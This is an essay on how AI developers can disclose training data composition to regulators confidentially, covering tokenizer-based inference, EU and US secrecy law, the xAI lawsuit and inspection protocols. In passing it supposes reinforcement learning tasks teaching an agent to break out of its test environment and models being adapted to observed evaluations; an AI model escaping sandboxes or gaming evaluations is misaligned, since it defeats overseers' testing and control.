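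*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that private lead from benchmark scores for 809 models. It separates the effect of computing power from industry-wide progress and from each company's own advantage. Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Among smaller models, though, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. On these figures, a stolen recipe would help a maker of small, cheap models more than a company trying to reach the frontier.

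The results of Mertens and colleagues warrant caution because their data end in March 2025 and their measure of company advantage includes engineering skill and everything else a firm does well.

None of this research estimates the value of reinforcement learning tasks. *pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, so the tasks may well be the most valuable part of the records.

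### What outsiders can already work out

Some of the data mix is not very secret. Many companies publish their language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found that a tokenizer reveals the proportions of the different kinds of text its developer used to build it.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order. GPT-4o's 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that its tokenizer was trained on a lot of computer code.

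To turn the list into proportions, the researchers collected sample text for each category and applied the merges one at a time. Suppose that the tokenizer merged pair *m* at some step. That pair must have been at least as common in the original data as any other pair *p*, so the unknown shares *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on must satisfy

*a*₁*c*₁(*m*) + *a*₂*c*₂(*m*) + … ≥ *a*₁*c*₁(*p*) + *a*₂*c*₂(*p*) + …

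where *c*₁(*m*) is how often the pair occurs in a standard amount of text from category 1. Each merge adds more of these inequalities. Samples never match the original data perfectly, so a standard optimisation method finds the shares that violate the inequalities least.

Hayase and colleagues' estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers with known mixes of five languages, and by a little over 1 point for five kinds of English text, which are harder to tell apart. They then estimated that code made up 63 per cent of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that the share of text in languages other than English rose from 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's tokenizer to 39 per cent for GPT-4o's.

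The method's main weakness is that a developer may build its tokenizer from different data than its model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for its first Llama model, but the method's estimate from the tokenizer was 23 per cent. A tokenizer can also be out of date, as when OpenAI reused GPT-3.5's for GPT-4, and a company can keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3's. Tokenizers don't reveal filter thresholds, the order of training stages or reinforcement learning tasks. A developer that publishes its tokenizer has a weak case for keeping its rough split between languages and code secret, but a much better case for withholding these other details.

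### When disclosure costs less than withholding

Suppose that the law requires a developer to give its records to a custodian. The developer can comply and risk a leak, or hold back the valuable parts and risk a fine. If it cares only about expected cost, it will withhold when

chance of a leak × loss from a leak > chance of detection × fine.

The longer a custodian keeps the records, the greater the chance of a leak. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of at least one leak in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

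In an example with invented figures, a leak would cost the developer €2 billion, and the risk of one is 2 per cent a year. The fine for withholding information is €600 million, the AI Act's maximum for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. The custodian has a 20 per cent chance of noticing that something is missing, so the expected fine is €120 million.

| Invented case | Expected loss if it discloses | Expected fine if it withholds | Cheaper choice |
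|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian keeps records for five years | €192 million | €120 million | Withhold |
| Custodian keeps records for two years | €79 million | €120 million | Disclose |
| Five years, but a 40% chance of detection | €192 million | €240 million | Disclose |
| Five years, but a leak costs only €1 billion | €96 million | €120 million | Disclose |
| Five years, but the secret loses half its value each year | €76 million | €120 million | Disclose |

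The break-even point in the original case is just over three years. However, deleting records early could hinder investigators, who may need them after an incident or when someone finds a backdoor in an old model.

Early deletion also helps less when secrets lose their value quickly. If a secret loses half its value each year, cutting retention from five years to two lowers the expected loss only from €76 million to €60 million, because most of the risk comes early. For such secrets, a custodian should focus more on security in the first months than on the deletion date.

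All these results depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Hackers have stolen companies' confidential documents from regulators before, but we can't use those thefts to work out the yearly risk for a custodian that does not yet exist. The loss from a leak is just as uncertain, and developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is that a regulator may use what it learns. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators obtain information, observes that firms hold much of what regulators need and have little reason to share it if the likely result is a heavier burden. In the invented two-year case, the developer would withhold its records again if it expected them to bring €50 million in new compliance costs or legal claims. Even if the regulator never leaked anything, a developer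 would still withhold records showing that it had broken the law.

Developers can also disclose partially by giving vague answers, as OpenAI did when it listed "region-specific portals" instead of domain names. It is harder to fine a company for vagueness than for a missing file, so the chance of detection assumed in the model is probably too high for this kind of evasion.

Secrets can also leak when employees change jobs or contractors make mistakes. Hurel and colleagues recount that a contractor left a folder open to the public with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. If a secret is going to leak through a contractor anyway, sharing it with the custodian adds little to the developer's expected loss. But the developer's calculation ignores harm to other people, such as the users of a model that someone poisoned with the help of leaked records.

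Secrecy also affects how a regulator should interpret a developer's silence. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that, if sellers can prove their claims at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Sellers with good products then speak up, and soon only the worst stay silent. This reasoning fails when disclosure risks a leak, because a developer with spotless records may stay silent to protect a valuable training recipe. Developers with something to hide can then give the same reason for their silence, which they could not credibly do if everyone trusted the custodian of the information.

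Finally, the model covers only a single disclosure, but developers and regulators deal with each other for years. A developer that misleads a regulator can expect closer inspection afterwards. Coglianese and his co-authors argue that continuing informal contact can bring out information that formal demands miss. AI companies have also shown some sign of reciprocity. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, Anthropic's chief science officer released Anthropic's record "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He noted that labs rarely share such data. That exchange was public, though, and neither company revealed how it achieved its results.

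Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a better guide to confidential disclosure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In return, Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, aiming to withhold anything that "could accelerate other AI developers".

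Anthropic faced no fine, yet it showed an outsider material that it considered too valuable to publish. But it had agreed to the assessment and controlled what was released from it. A regulator can hardly give every company a veto over its findings, so it needs another way to earn the same confidence.

### Why a custodian might break its word

A custodian has good reason to promise secrecy before it receives a developer's records, but less reason to keep the promise once it has them. It may want to publish a damaging fact during a scandal, or a minister may ask it to help a domestic AI company. A developer that foresees this will trust the promise less, even if the officials who make it are sincere.

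Repeated dealings restrain the custodian only if it values the future. Suppose that developers' candour is worth *b* to it each year, that it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, and that developers stop being candid once they catch it breaking its word. If *q* is the chance that they catch it, the custodian keeps its promise when

gain from breaking the promise ≤ *q* × *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

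If detection is certain and *d* is 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds nine years' worth of candour. An agency head who expects to leave soon might have a *d* of 0.5, which lowers the threshold to one year's worth. If developers trace only one leak in ten, the threshold for the patient custodian, with *d* at 0.9, falls from nine years' worth to less than one.

Leaks of training composition would be especially hard to trace, because a rival that received a set of proportions would use them to train a better model and could say it had found them by experiment. A regulator's or auditor's concern for its reputation is therefore weak protection on its own.

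A promise is credible only if breaking it would be difficult, detectable or punishable. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because people would not otherwise trust it to honour a contract. A custodian would likewise benefit if developers could sue it for leaks, or if someone else kept the logs of who opened which file.

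Penalties cannot undo a leak, because a court cannot make a competitor forget a data mix. The custodian's promise of confidentiality is more believable if it never has the means to break it, for instance because its inspectors read the records on the developer's premises and take no copies. The inspectors would still remember some of what they read, but they could not memorise forty terabytes of data.

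## Legal duties of secrecy and their exceptions

A law can make a custodian's promise of secrecy more believable by punishing anyone who breaks it. But secrecy laws have exceptions, and a careful developer will read them before handing over any information.

Suppose a developer has an internal document that gives the exact data mix of its new model, the thresholds and miss rates of its filters, and a breakdown of its reinforcement learning tasks. If a regulator in Brussels or Washington obtains this document, a rival's lawyers, a journalist or a legislative committee might then ask the regulator for it.

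### How the AI Office could obtain it

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It would have to request this document as other information, because the Act's list of required documentation doesn't include mixing proportions. A formal request, such as those the AI Office began sending in August, must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false answer.

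Under Article 78, the AI Office may request only data that is strictly necessary for its work. A provider could use that limit to resist a question about the share of code in its pre-training mix, but it would have a weak case for withholding how much hazardous biology material its filter missed. If the provider refuses to answer, or deliberately or carelessly gives an incomplete answer, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

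Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents leave it unsure whether a provider has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what access the Office may demand, including access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure. This access may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees.

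The list does not include training datasets. The AI Act explicitly gives authorities access to the training data of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so a provider could argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could reply that some employees can read the data, or it could request samples under Article 91. The AI Office currently has a clearer right to the developer's document than to the data it would need to check it.

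### What the Commission owes the developer

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, secure the information they receive and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a duty of professional secrecy that continues after an official leaves office.

Anyone harmed by a breach can sue the EU for damages. Stanley Adams, a former executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, won such a case in 1985. He had told the Commission in confidence about Roche's anti-competitive contracts, and the Commission later gave Roche documents that helped the company identify him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable because it had not warned Adams of the danger, but halved the damages because he had been careless too. A developer would find it harder than Adams did to show where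 a leaked data mix came from.

The duty to delete is vague because the European Commission could plausibly say that it needs a document for as long as it can still fine the provider. For most kinds of misconduct it has five years to do so, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. In the earlier invented example of a €2 billion secret, keeping the document for ten years instead of five would raise the developer's expected loss from €192 million to €366 million. A fixed deletion date, with extensions only for open cases, would make the promise to delete easier to rely on.

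Article 78 also has exceptions. It does not stop authorities from circulating warnings, and its protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the general public interest. An official who gave a newspaper proof that a developer had lied about hazardous data might therefore have a defence to a trade secrets claim, but could still face discipline for bypassing the EU's internal whistleblowing procedure.

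### When a rival's lawyers can read it

A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. That evidence is usually its own paperwork, but it can include another company's documents. For example, the Commission might accuse Company B of hiding that it trained on Company A's outputs, and use Company A's composition document as part of the evidence.

Company B itself would get a copy with the business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts would normally get the whole file without redactions. The European Commission must know their names in advance, and they may not be employees of Company B. They must sign terms of disclosure and may use what they read only for that case or related ones under the AI Act. The Commission can make them read the file at its offices. In exceptional circumstances it can withhold a document even from them, if the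 likely harm to Company A outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

Protection is weakest after the investigation ends. An outside expert who takes a job with Company B or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. The rule does not forbid the job. A lawyer will probably forget the numbers in a data mix, but the technical experts who can understand them are the people AI companies most want to hire.

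The Commission can also release a secret on its own initiative if it finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first tell the owner, who has one week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a release date at least another week away, which gives the owner time to ask the EU's General Court for an emergency order. This safeguard comes from a 1986 case in which the chemical company AKZO complained that the Commission had passed its documents to a competitor. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must have the chance to sue before the Commission discloses its secrets.

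Companies can also lose protection through their own conduct. If a company does not mark and justify its secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that supplies documents voluntarily automatically agrees that the other side may see them under these rules. This is slightly perverse, because regulators depend on companies sharing information informally, but documents supplied under compulsion are not much safer.

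### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation in March 2026 and invited comments. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, gave its view in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, broadly supported the draft but wanted it to go further (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

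| Issue | Industry's request | Future of Life Institute's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings (14 days in the draft) | Four weeks, or two months in complex cases | None | 21 days |
| Time to object to the release of a secret | Extensions to the one-week limit | None | One week |
| Unredacted files for outside lawyers and experts | Only what each person needs to know | None | Kept |
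| Depth of access to the model | Ordinary queries first, anything deeper as a last resort | Versions with and without safeguards | Up to employee level or beyond, if appropriate to the evaluation |
| Experts' independence | A formal right to object to an expert | Public declarations of interests and a 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | Declarations of interests; providers may comment; no ban |
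| Experts' security | Compulsory protocols and deletion | None | Article 78's security and deletion duties apply |
| Publishing evaluation results | None | Redacted summaries | No duty to publish |

The rules on experts changed the most. Uuk had pointed out that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the drug industry during the previous three years. But few people outside AI companies can evaluate a frontier model, so he proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028 and applying strict limits after that. The European Commission must instead consider an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect secrets, but a provider's complaint is sufficient grounds only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its case. The rules do not prevent one expert from evaluating several competitors,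 although CCIA Europe had warned that this could spread the companies' secrets.

The two groups also disagreed about logs. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" any logging of its access to a model. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that the AI Act requires. The final text drops the words "and remove" but still lets the Commission order a provider to disable logging.

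Both sides have a point. Logs are one of the few ways to trace a leak to the official who caused it, but the Regulation does not say who should keep them while the provider's logging is switched off. An obvious compromise, which the final text omits, would be for a third party to keep the logs and show the provider nothing during the evaluation.

### When a member of the public asks

Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

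In cartel, merger and state aid cases, EU courts let the Commission presume that its whole investigation file is confidential without assessing each document, partly because special rules already govern who may see the file. The AI Act now has similar rules, so the courts would probably accept the same presumption for an AI Act investigation. The courts have been less protective of product files. In 2020 the Court of Justice rejected a general presumption of confidentiality for the clinical study reports that drug companies send to the European Medicines Agency, and required companies to explain how releasing particular passages would harm them.

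A requester who relies on the public interest needs a specific argument. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered access to technical standards for toy safety because they formed part of EU law, and people must be able to read the law. That reasoning would not help someone requesting a model's training data mix. A requester with evidence that the model had caused serious harm would have a better argument, but the Commission might still release only the filter results and black out the rest.

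A developer's claim to secrecy also weakens with time. In a 2018 case about a German financial regulator, the Court of Justice held that business secrets generally lose their protection after five years. A company can keep the protection by showing that the secrets are still essential to its commercial position, but few developers could show this for a five-year-old mix of training data.

### The same document in Washington

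An American agency would probably receive the document differently. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports. A developer might also voluntarily share the document with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, to help the centre design its tests.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal, which falls on the individual more directly than anything in the AI Act. But the Trade Secrets Act doesn't generally cover the staff of outside contractors, whom an agency would have to bind by contract, and it doesn't cover state officials at all. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, although they can ask a court to overturn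 an agency's decision to release their information.

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, most courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

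A composition document would easily pass this test if CAISSI promised secrecy. The Court did not decide whether information is confidential without such a promise, so a developer should get one in writing. The developer should also avoid publishing parts of the document elsewhere, because it could then hardly claim to have kept those parts private.

Since 2016, an agency withholding a record has also needed to foresee some harm from releasing it, unless another law prohibits release. The Trade Secrets Act will often prohibit it. Unlike EU law, Exemption 4 has no public-interest override, so a journalist could not obtain the record by showing that people urgently needed to know its contents. If the agency planned to release the record anyway, a 1987 executive order would require it to notify the developer and consider the developer's objections.

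Congress has a much better chance than a journalist of obtaining confidential information from an agency. The Freedom of Information Act expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, on the assumption that the legislators would handle them responsibly. If they do not, the company has little recourse, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber. The European Parliament can also ask the Commission for confidential documents, under an agreement that restricts who may read them and how.

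### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53, which regulates the most capable models, does not require developers to disclose their training composition. Large developers must publish a safety framework but may redact trade secrets from it. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention rule is a sensible check on excessive secrecy claims, because an investigator could later compare the two versions.

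Part of a composition document could still reach the state through an incident report. For example, if reinforcement learning tasks had taught an agent to break out of its test environment, the developer might have to report that. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, along with the confidential risk assessments that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies without the developer's consent, but they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

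New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that both laws explicitly exempt trade secrets from disclosure. New York's general public records law protects other commercial information only if its release would cause substantial injury to a company's competitive position, much like the federal test that the Supreme Court abandoned. The same document could therefore be confidential at a federal agency but have its confidentiality disputed under New York law.

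### When breaking a promise requires compensation

None of these rules prevents a legislature from changing the law later. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading American case on such changes. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this violated the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation.

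The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep marked trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data under stated rules | No |

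Only the explicit promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The case is useful to a custodian that wants developers to trust it, because a clear promise in a statute creates a right to compensation if the government later breaks it. Congress could not withdraw the promise from companies that had already relied on it without compensating them, but it could offer new submitters worse terms. The Court also refused to block the disclosures, since Monsanto could seek payment afterwards. A developer whose data mix was disclosed might likewise win compensation, but only after years of argument over what the mix was worth.

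By contrast, Musser (2026) suggests in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that regulators who want to publish what they collect should avoid promising secrecy and let companies claim compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. Avoiding that promise may reduce the risk of a lawsuit, though some scholars think the government cannot make companies give up their property rights in exchange for a licence. The lack of a promise would also make developers less willing to be candid. A law could avoid this conflict by listing the few items the regulator may publish and promising to keep everything else secret.

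Musser found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them without compensating the companies. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication completely destroyed the companies' property. The other applied the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

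### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI relied on these precedents when it sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on public training data summaries. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), his order accepted that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but found xAI's claims too general to show that its own were. Fisher Phillips' *Court upholds California AI transparency law* reports that the judge also doubted xAI's argument that the law was vague, because xAI had used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own filing.

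Hattingh had predicted the problem with the takings claim. A company can say it filters its data without revealing how, and AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary. Hattingh thinks xAI has a better argument about older models. California can say that developers accept its disclosure rules when they choose to do business there, but AB 2013 also covers models released since January 2022, and a company cannot undo those releases.

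*Monsanto* supports California on the question of developers' expectations, because the state never promised to keep training data summaries secret. It is less clear whether selling a chatbot is a privilege that the state can make conditional on disclosure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a rule that made farmers surrender part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous and farmers did not need special permission to sell them. California would presumably argue that a frontier AI model is more like a pesticide than like raisins.

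xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. xAI maintains that even a partial account of its sources would tell rivals what to collect, while California replies that the company has still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

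The free speech claim could have wider effects than the takings claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that supporters of AB 2013 want the court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. xAI calls for strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

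One argument for AB 2013 favours confidential disclosure. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a group that supports the law, says that without it the public cannot tell whether developers have removed data that would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A high-level summary would not settle that question, but a regulator could learn in confidence how much of this data a developer's filter misses. Hattingh also counts it in xAI's favour that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest.

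### How older regimes let secrets out

Pesticide, drug and bank regulators have held confidential information for decades. US law allows some release in all three fields.

| | Release to courts | Release to Congress | Release in the public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide formulas | The EPA may reveal a formula at a public hearing when necessary | Congress can demand them, as with other agency records | The EPA may publish certain protected details to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment |
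| Drug master files | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may reveal trade secrets in cases under the drug law | The secrecy rule expressly exempts Congress | No specific override for manufacturing secrets |
| Bank supervisory information | A judge may order release for good cause | The criminal ban on disclosure by examiners exempts orders from Congress | The regulator may release its own findings |

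US pesticide law protects manufacturing information more strictly than safety evidence. The public can see most health and safety studies, though the EPA may not knowingly give them to multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Manufacturing processes are normally secret, as are the identities of "inert" ingredients, which do not themselves kill pests. The EPA must usually give a company 30 days' notice before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, whereas the AI Act's rules allow one week for objections.

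Even so, courts have sometimes found pesticide secrecy excessive. In 1996 a federal court ordered the EPA to release the names of inert ingredients in several products because the companies had failed to show that the names would help competitors. *Argus Leader* has since removed that test, so the companies might well win today. EU law favors disclosure more strongly because it presumes an overriding public interest in information about emissions into the environment. In 2019 the General Court relied on that presumption to overturn a refusal to release unpublished cancer studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. The AI Act has no such presumption for information about hazardous capabilities. If legislators added one, it could cover the results of safety filters without exposing the data mix.

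A drug master file lets a company that makes a drug ingredient disclose the recipe to the FDA without revealing it to customers. The company files the recipe with the agency and gives each customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file. When a customer applies to sell a drug, the FDA reads the file as part of that application. If it finds a fault, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only that the file is deficient. The FDA does not approve the file on its own. It publishes a list of files and their holders, but not the files' contents.

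Drug regulators' system of confidential supplier files could also suit AI companies, which buy training data from contractors that also supply their competitors. A contractor could file its reinforcement learning tasks and grading rules with the regulator once, and each developer could refer to the file without seeing the parts it had not bought. The regulator would also learn which developers shared a supplier. The system works for drugs partly because regulators can withhold approval from a product that relies on a deficient file. The AI Act does not require approval before a provider releases a general-purpose model, so the AI Office would have less power to make contractors take part.

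The drug regulator has also broken its promise by accident. A small manufacturer, Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, accused the FDA of posting on its website secrets about how the company made a thyroid drug. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed the company to pursue a claim for damages.

Bank supervision has the broadest secrecy of the three fields. Supervisors treat their ratings and examination reports as government property, and a bank generally may not publish its own rating without permission. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers nearly everything related to bank examinations, and the agency does not have to show that the information is a trade secret. These rules do not stop hackers, who read officials' email at one US bank regulator in a breach it disclosed in 2025.

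Courts do not always defer to regulators' claims of secrecy. The "bank examination privilege" protects a supervisor's opinions but not purely factual material, and a judge can override it if a litigant's need is great enough. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use its own regulations to stop a bank from obeying a court's order to produce documents. A copyright holder suing an AI developer would mostly want facts, such as which books the developer used, and would usually demand them from the developer directly. Secrecy rules for the custodian would not protect those facts from disclosure.

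Supervisors have also released secrets to explain their own failures. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published confidential examination reports and letters along with its review of what had gone wrong. Few people objected, perhaps because the bank had little competitive position left to protect. An AI developer whose model caused a disaster might still be in business and have training methods that its rivals wanted.

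Bank law also offers a protection that AI developers lack. Under a federal statute, a bank can give its supervisor a confidential memo from its lawyers and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. Most US courts have refused to create this protection where no statute provides it. If a developer gave CAISI its lawyers' opinion on a bulk download of books, copyright holders could argue that it had given up its right to withhold the opinion from them. Unless Congress extends the bank rule to AI, developers have a good reason not to share such opinions with the government, even when the opinions would explain where the data came from.

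## Inspecting records without taking copies

Most of these exceptions apply only to documents that a regulator holds. If the records stay with the developer, the regulator can lose, publish or give to a legislative committee only its own notes. EU access rules cover only documents in an institution's possession, and US law makes a similar distinction. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the raw data from a diabetes study because a private research group held them, even though the government had paid for the study and had a right to obtain the data.

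Suppose an overseer wants to know how much hazardous virology got past a developer's filter. The two sides agree on the exact question and the datasets it covers. The developer then freezes those datasets and the related logs so that nobody can edit or delete them. A hash commitment, a short value computed from a file, can later show whether anyone did. The inspector visits the developer's premises and searches the data on a machine with no outside connection. The developer then checks the inspector's notes for unrelated secrets, and the inspector leaves with the filter's miss rate and perhaps a few sample documents.

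The developer loads the data, runs the machine and reviews the notes, so the inspector depends on the developer's cooperation throughout. Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show how this works when the two sides don't trust each other.

### The search room in the OpenAI copyright cases

In September 2024 a group of authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, agreed with OpenAI on how their representatives could examine its training data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that OpenAI would put the datasets on a secured computer without internet or network access at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and they could not copy any training data into their notes. A federal magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*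 (2024). The news site Futurism said this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view the data.

The New York Times got a similar arrangement in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. According to a joint filing by the Times and several other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. OpenAI instead offered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could run searches on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

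The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) sets out a full protocol of this kind for the data that Microsoft used to post-train OpenAI's models. Its main rules are:

- Inspectors give five days' notice of a visit, and Microsoft learns each person's name at least five business days before they first see the data.
- Phones, cameras, drives and other recording devices stay outside the room.
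- Inspectors write notes on a separate computer. They may record statistics and the names of files, but may not copy the data itself or write in code.
- Microsoft may watch through the window, so to speak, but only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.
- Inspectors who want to take an excerpt away must ask. Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object, and the two sides then have three more to discuss the objection before the inspectors can go to the judge.

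The protocol also requires Microsoft to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock when inspectors need to run long searches. Inspectors can bring their own software if Microsoft approves it, normally with seven days' notice.

These delays are tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts for years, but they would be a serious problem for an outside assessor. The EU's Code of Practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and one disputed excerpt could take up half of that time.

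The rule on notes would also need changing. It stops inspectors from copying text, which is sensible when the text might include private information or copyrighted books. But it explicitly lets them record file sizes, and anyone with the size of every file could calculate much of the data mix. A safety regulator would want nearly the opposite rule, one that lets inspectors copy a few hazardous documents but not list the file sizes.

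In the copyright case, limits on who may read the notes partly solve this problem. The court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each side's outside lawyers and experts read the other's most sensitive material. Up to five of each side's in-house lawyers can also read it, except for licensing agreements, if they have no role in competitive or editorial decisions. The order makes an exception for four named people at the Times, including its publisher, who may read Microsoft's sensitive documents if they don't concern licensing. Letting a newspaper publisher read them is a fairly small risk, but the risk would be much larger with an AI expert who might join a rival developer.

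### The erased searches

The publishers' experts began work in San Francisco on 1 November 2024. In the first week, according to News Plaintiffs, the experts had nearly a dozen disruptions, and OpenAI shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). On 14 November, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of the machines, as eDiscovery Today (2024) reports. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the folder structure and file names that identified them. The publishers had to redo weeks of work, according to *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024).

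OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The company says that a change the Times requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, which the Times was wrongly using to store its results. In OpenAI's view, no actual data was lost, because the Times could run the searches again.

The publishers' lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. Whoever was at fault, the inspectors had stored the only copy of their work on a machine that the inspected company controlled. An overseer could cheaply avoid this by keeping its results on an encrypted drive that stays in the room but that only its own staff can open or erase.

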